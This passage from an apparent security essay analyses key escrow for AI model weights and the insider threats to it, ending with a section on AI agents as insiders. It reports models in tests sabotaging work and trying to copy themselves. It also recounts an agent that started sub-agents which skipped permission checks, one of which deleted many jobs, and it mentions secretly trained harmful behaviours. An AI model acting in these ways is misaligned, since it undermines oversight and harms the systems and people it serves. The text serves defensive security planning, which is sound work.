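Escrow is most useful when the only keyholder leaves or dies, and it also helps if the keyholder refuses to cooperate. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) mentions Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its network. The city got the passwords in 2008 only after its mayor visited Childs in jail.

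If San Francisco had kept a copy of the passwords in escrow, it might not have needed Childs. But an administrator who can change a password can make the escrowed copy useless. A developer has the same problem if one employee can encrypt the weights with a new key without depositing that key. Someone other than the person who changed the key should therefore test recovery after every change.

**An employee copies a working key.** A thief with a working key doesn't need to get another from a custodian. Anthropic dealt with a simpler version of this in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label its data obtained a key to its API, the service through which programs use its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they exploited a flaw in a data platform and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos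 Preview, which they could access for about two weeks.

Anthropic learned about the key from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors got no model weights, so closing the route ended their access. If they had copied a weight-encryption key and the encrypted weights, Anthropic could not have taken back either.

Escrow does not make that kind of theft less likely. To guard against it, the developer needs to keep the working key inside an HSM or secure enclave. Anthropic's rule of rejecting requests from unapproved locations also helps while the key stays in its systems, because a stolen login wouldn't work from the thief's own computer. The rule can't stop someone from using a copied key on copied weights.

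**An employee misuses a valid release process.** Suppose an engineer secretly trains a harmful behaviour into a model. If nobody notices, the company will approve and sign the model as usual, and every check on the file, including the signature check, will succeed.

Banerjee and Aarne consider it moderately likely that insiders will try to tamper with models. They point out that junior researchers may have direct access to training systems and data while attracting less attention than executives. If a developer signed each saved version of a model, it could detect a later swap, but not a fault that was already there at signing. To find such a fault, the developer would need to review the training data, test the model and keep records that an insider can't alter.

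Two employees who collude can defeat a rule that requires two approvals, whether the rule protects ordinary access or an escrowed key. Escrow adds risk because it creates a second group of insiders, as Abelson and colleagues warned.

The risk depends heavily on the size of the group. If each person again has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt, and any two of 50 employees can approve access for each other, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 26%. With ten employees, it falls to about 1.6%. The real danger is smaller because corrupt employees would still have to find each other. Even so, the calculation shows why Anthropic's reduction in the number of accounts with permanent access could matter more than another approval step.

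**An executive pressures the holders.** Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives need particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review it.

Adding outsiders helps only if recovery requires enough of them. In a 3-of-5 arrangement with three employees and two outsiders, an executive who controls the employees can recover access without either outsider. With two employees and three outsiders, the executive needs only one outsider. If each outsider independently has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

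If employees and outsiders held separate halves of the key, the executive would need to win over two of the three outsiders. On the same assumption, that is about 50 times less likely than winning over one. But the executive might ignore the escrow and order staff to change the rules for everyday decryption, so those rules need outside checks too.

**Someone stages an emergency.** Escrow makes a false report of a lost key more dangerous, because the report could persuade the custodians to release the key, where otherwise it would only cause confusion. The person reporting a loss might even have caused it.

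The custodians should notify people who don't report to the requester and have one of them confirm the loss. They should also send the recovered key directly to an HSM or secure enclave, so that the requester never has a readable copy. A requester who insists that the developer can't wait a day should have to explain why.

Google's emergency override lets staff run a program first and justify it later. That can be reasonable for software, since engineers can stop a bad program and restore the previous version. But once someone has copied a decryption key, a custodian can't take it back, so review has to come before release.

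### When the insider is an AI agent

AI agents can now have much the same access as employees. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that government agencies should treat such agents as a source of insider risk. An insider is someone with authorised access who causes harm, on purpose or by mistake, and an AI model can also have authorised access and cause harm. But most official definitions of an insider refer to a "person" or "personnel", so programmes designed to catch insiders may overlook AI.

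In tests, researchers have seen models sabotage work and try to copy themselves. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models that do this in artificial tests may not do it in ordinary use. They recommend testing models in conditions that resemble their actual use, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that would prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring failed.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an accident with agents inside the company. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that could act without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee's use of AI, so the company found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm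 this. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of AI on sensitive clusters.

Escrow would not have prevented the deletion, because the agents already had the access they needed. A developer could make its escrow less safe by letting agents handle recovery requests. If three custodians all used the same model to decide whether to release their shares, one mistake by the model could produce three approvals. A person should make each decision and confirm the request with another person at the developer through a channel that the agents cannot use.
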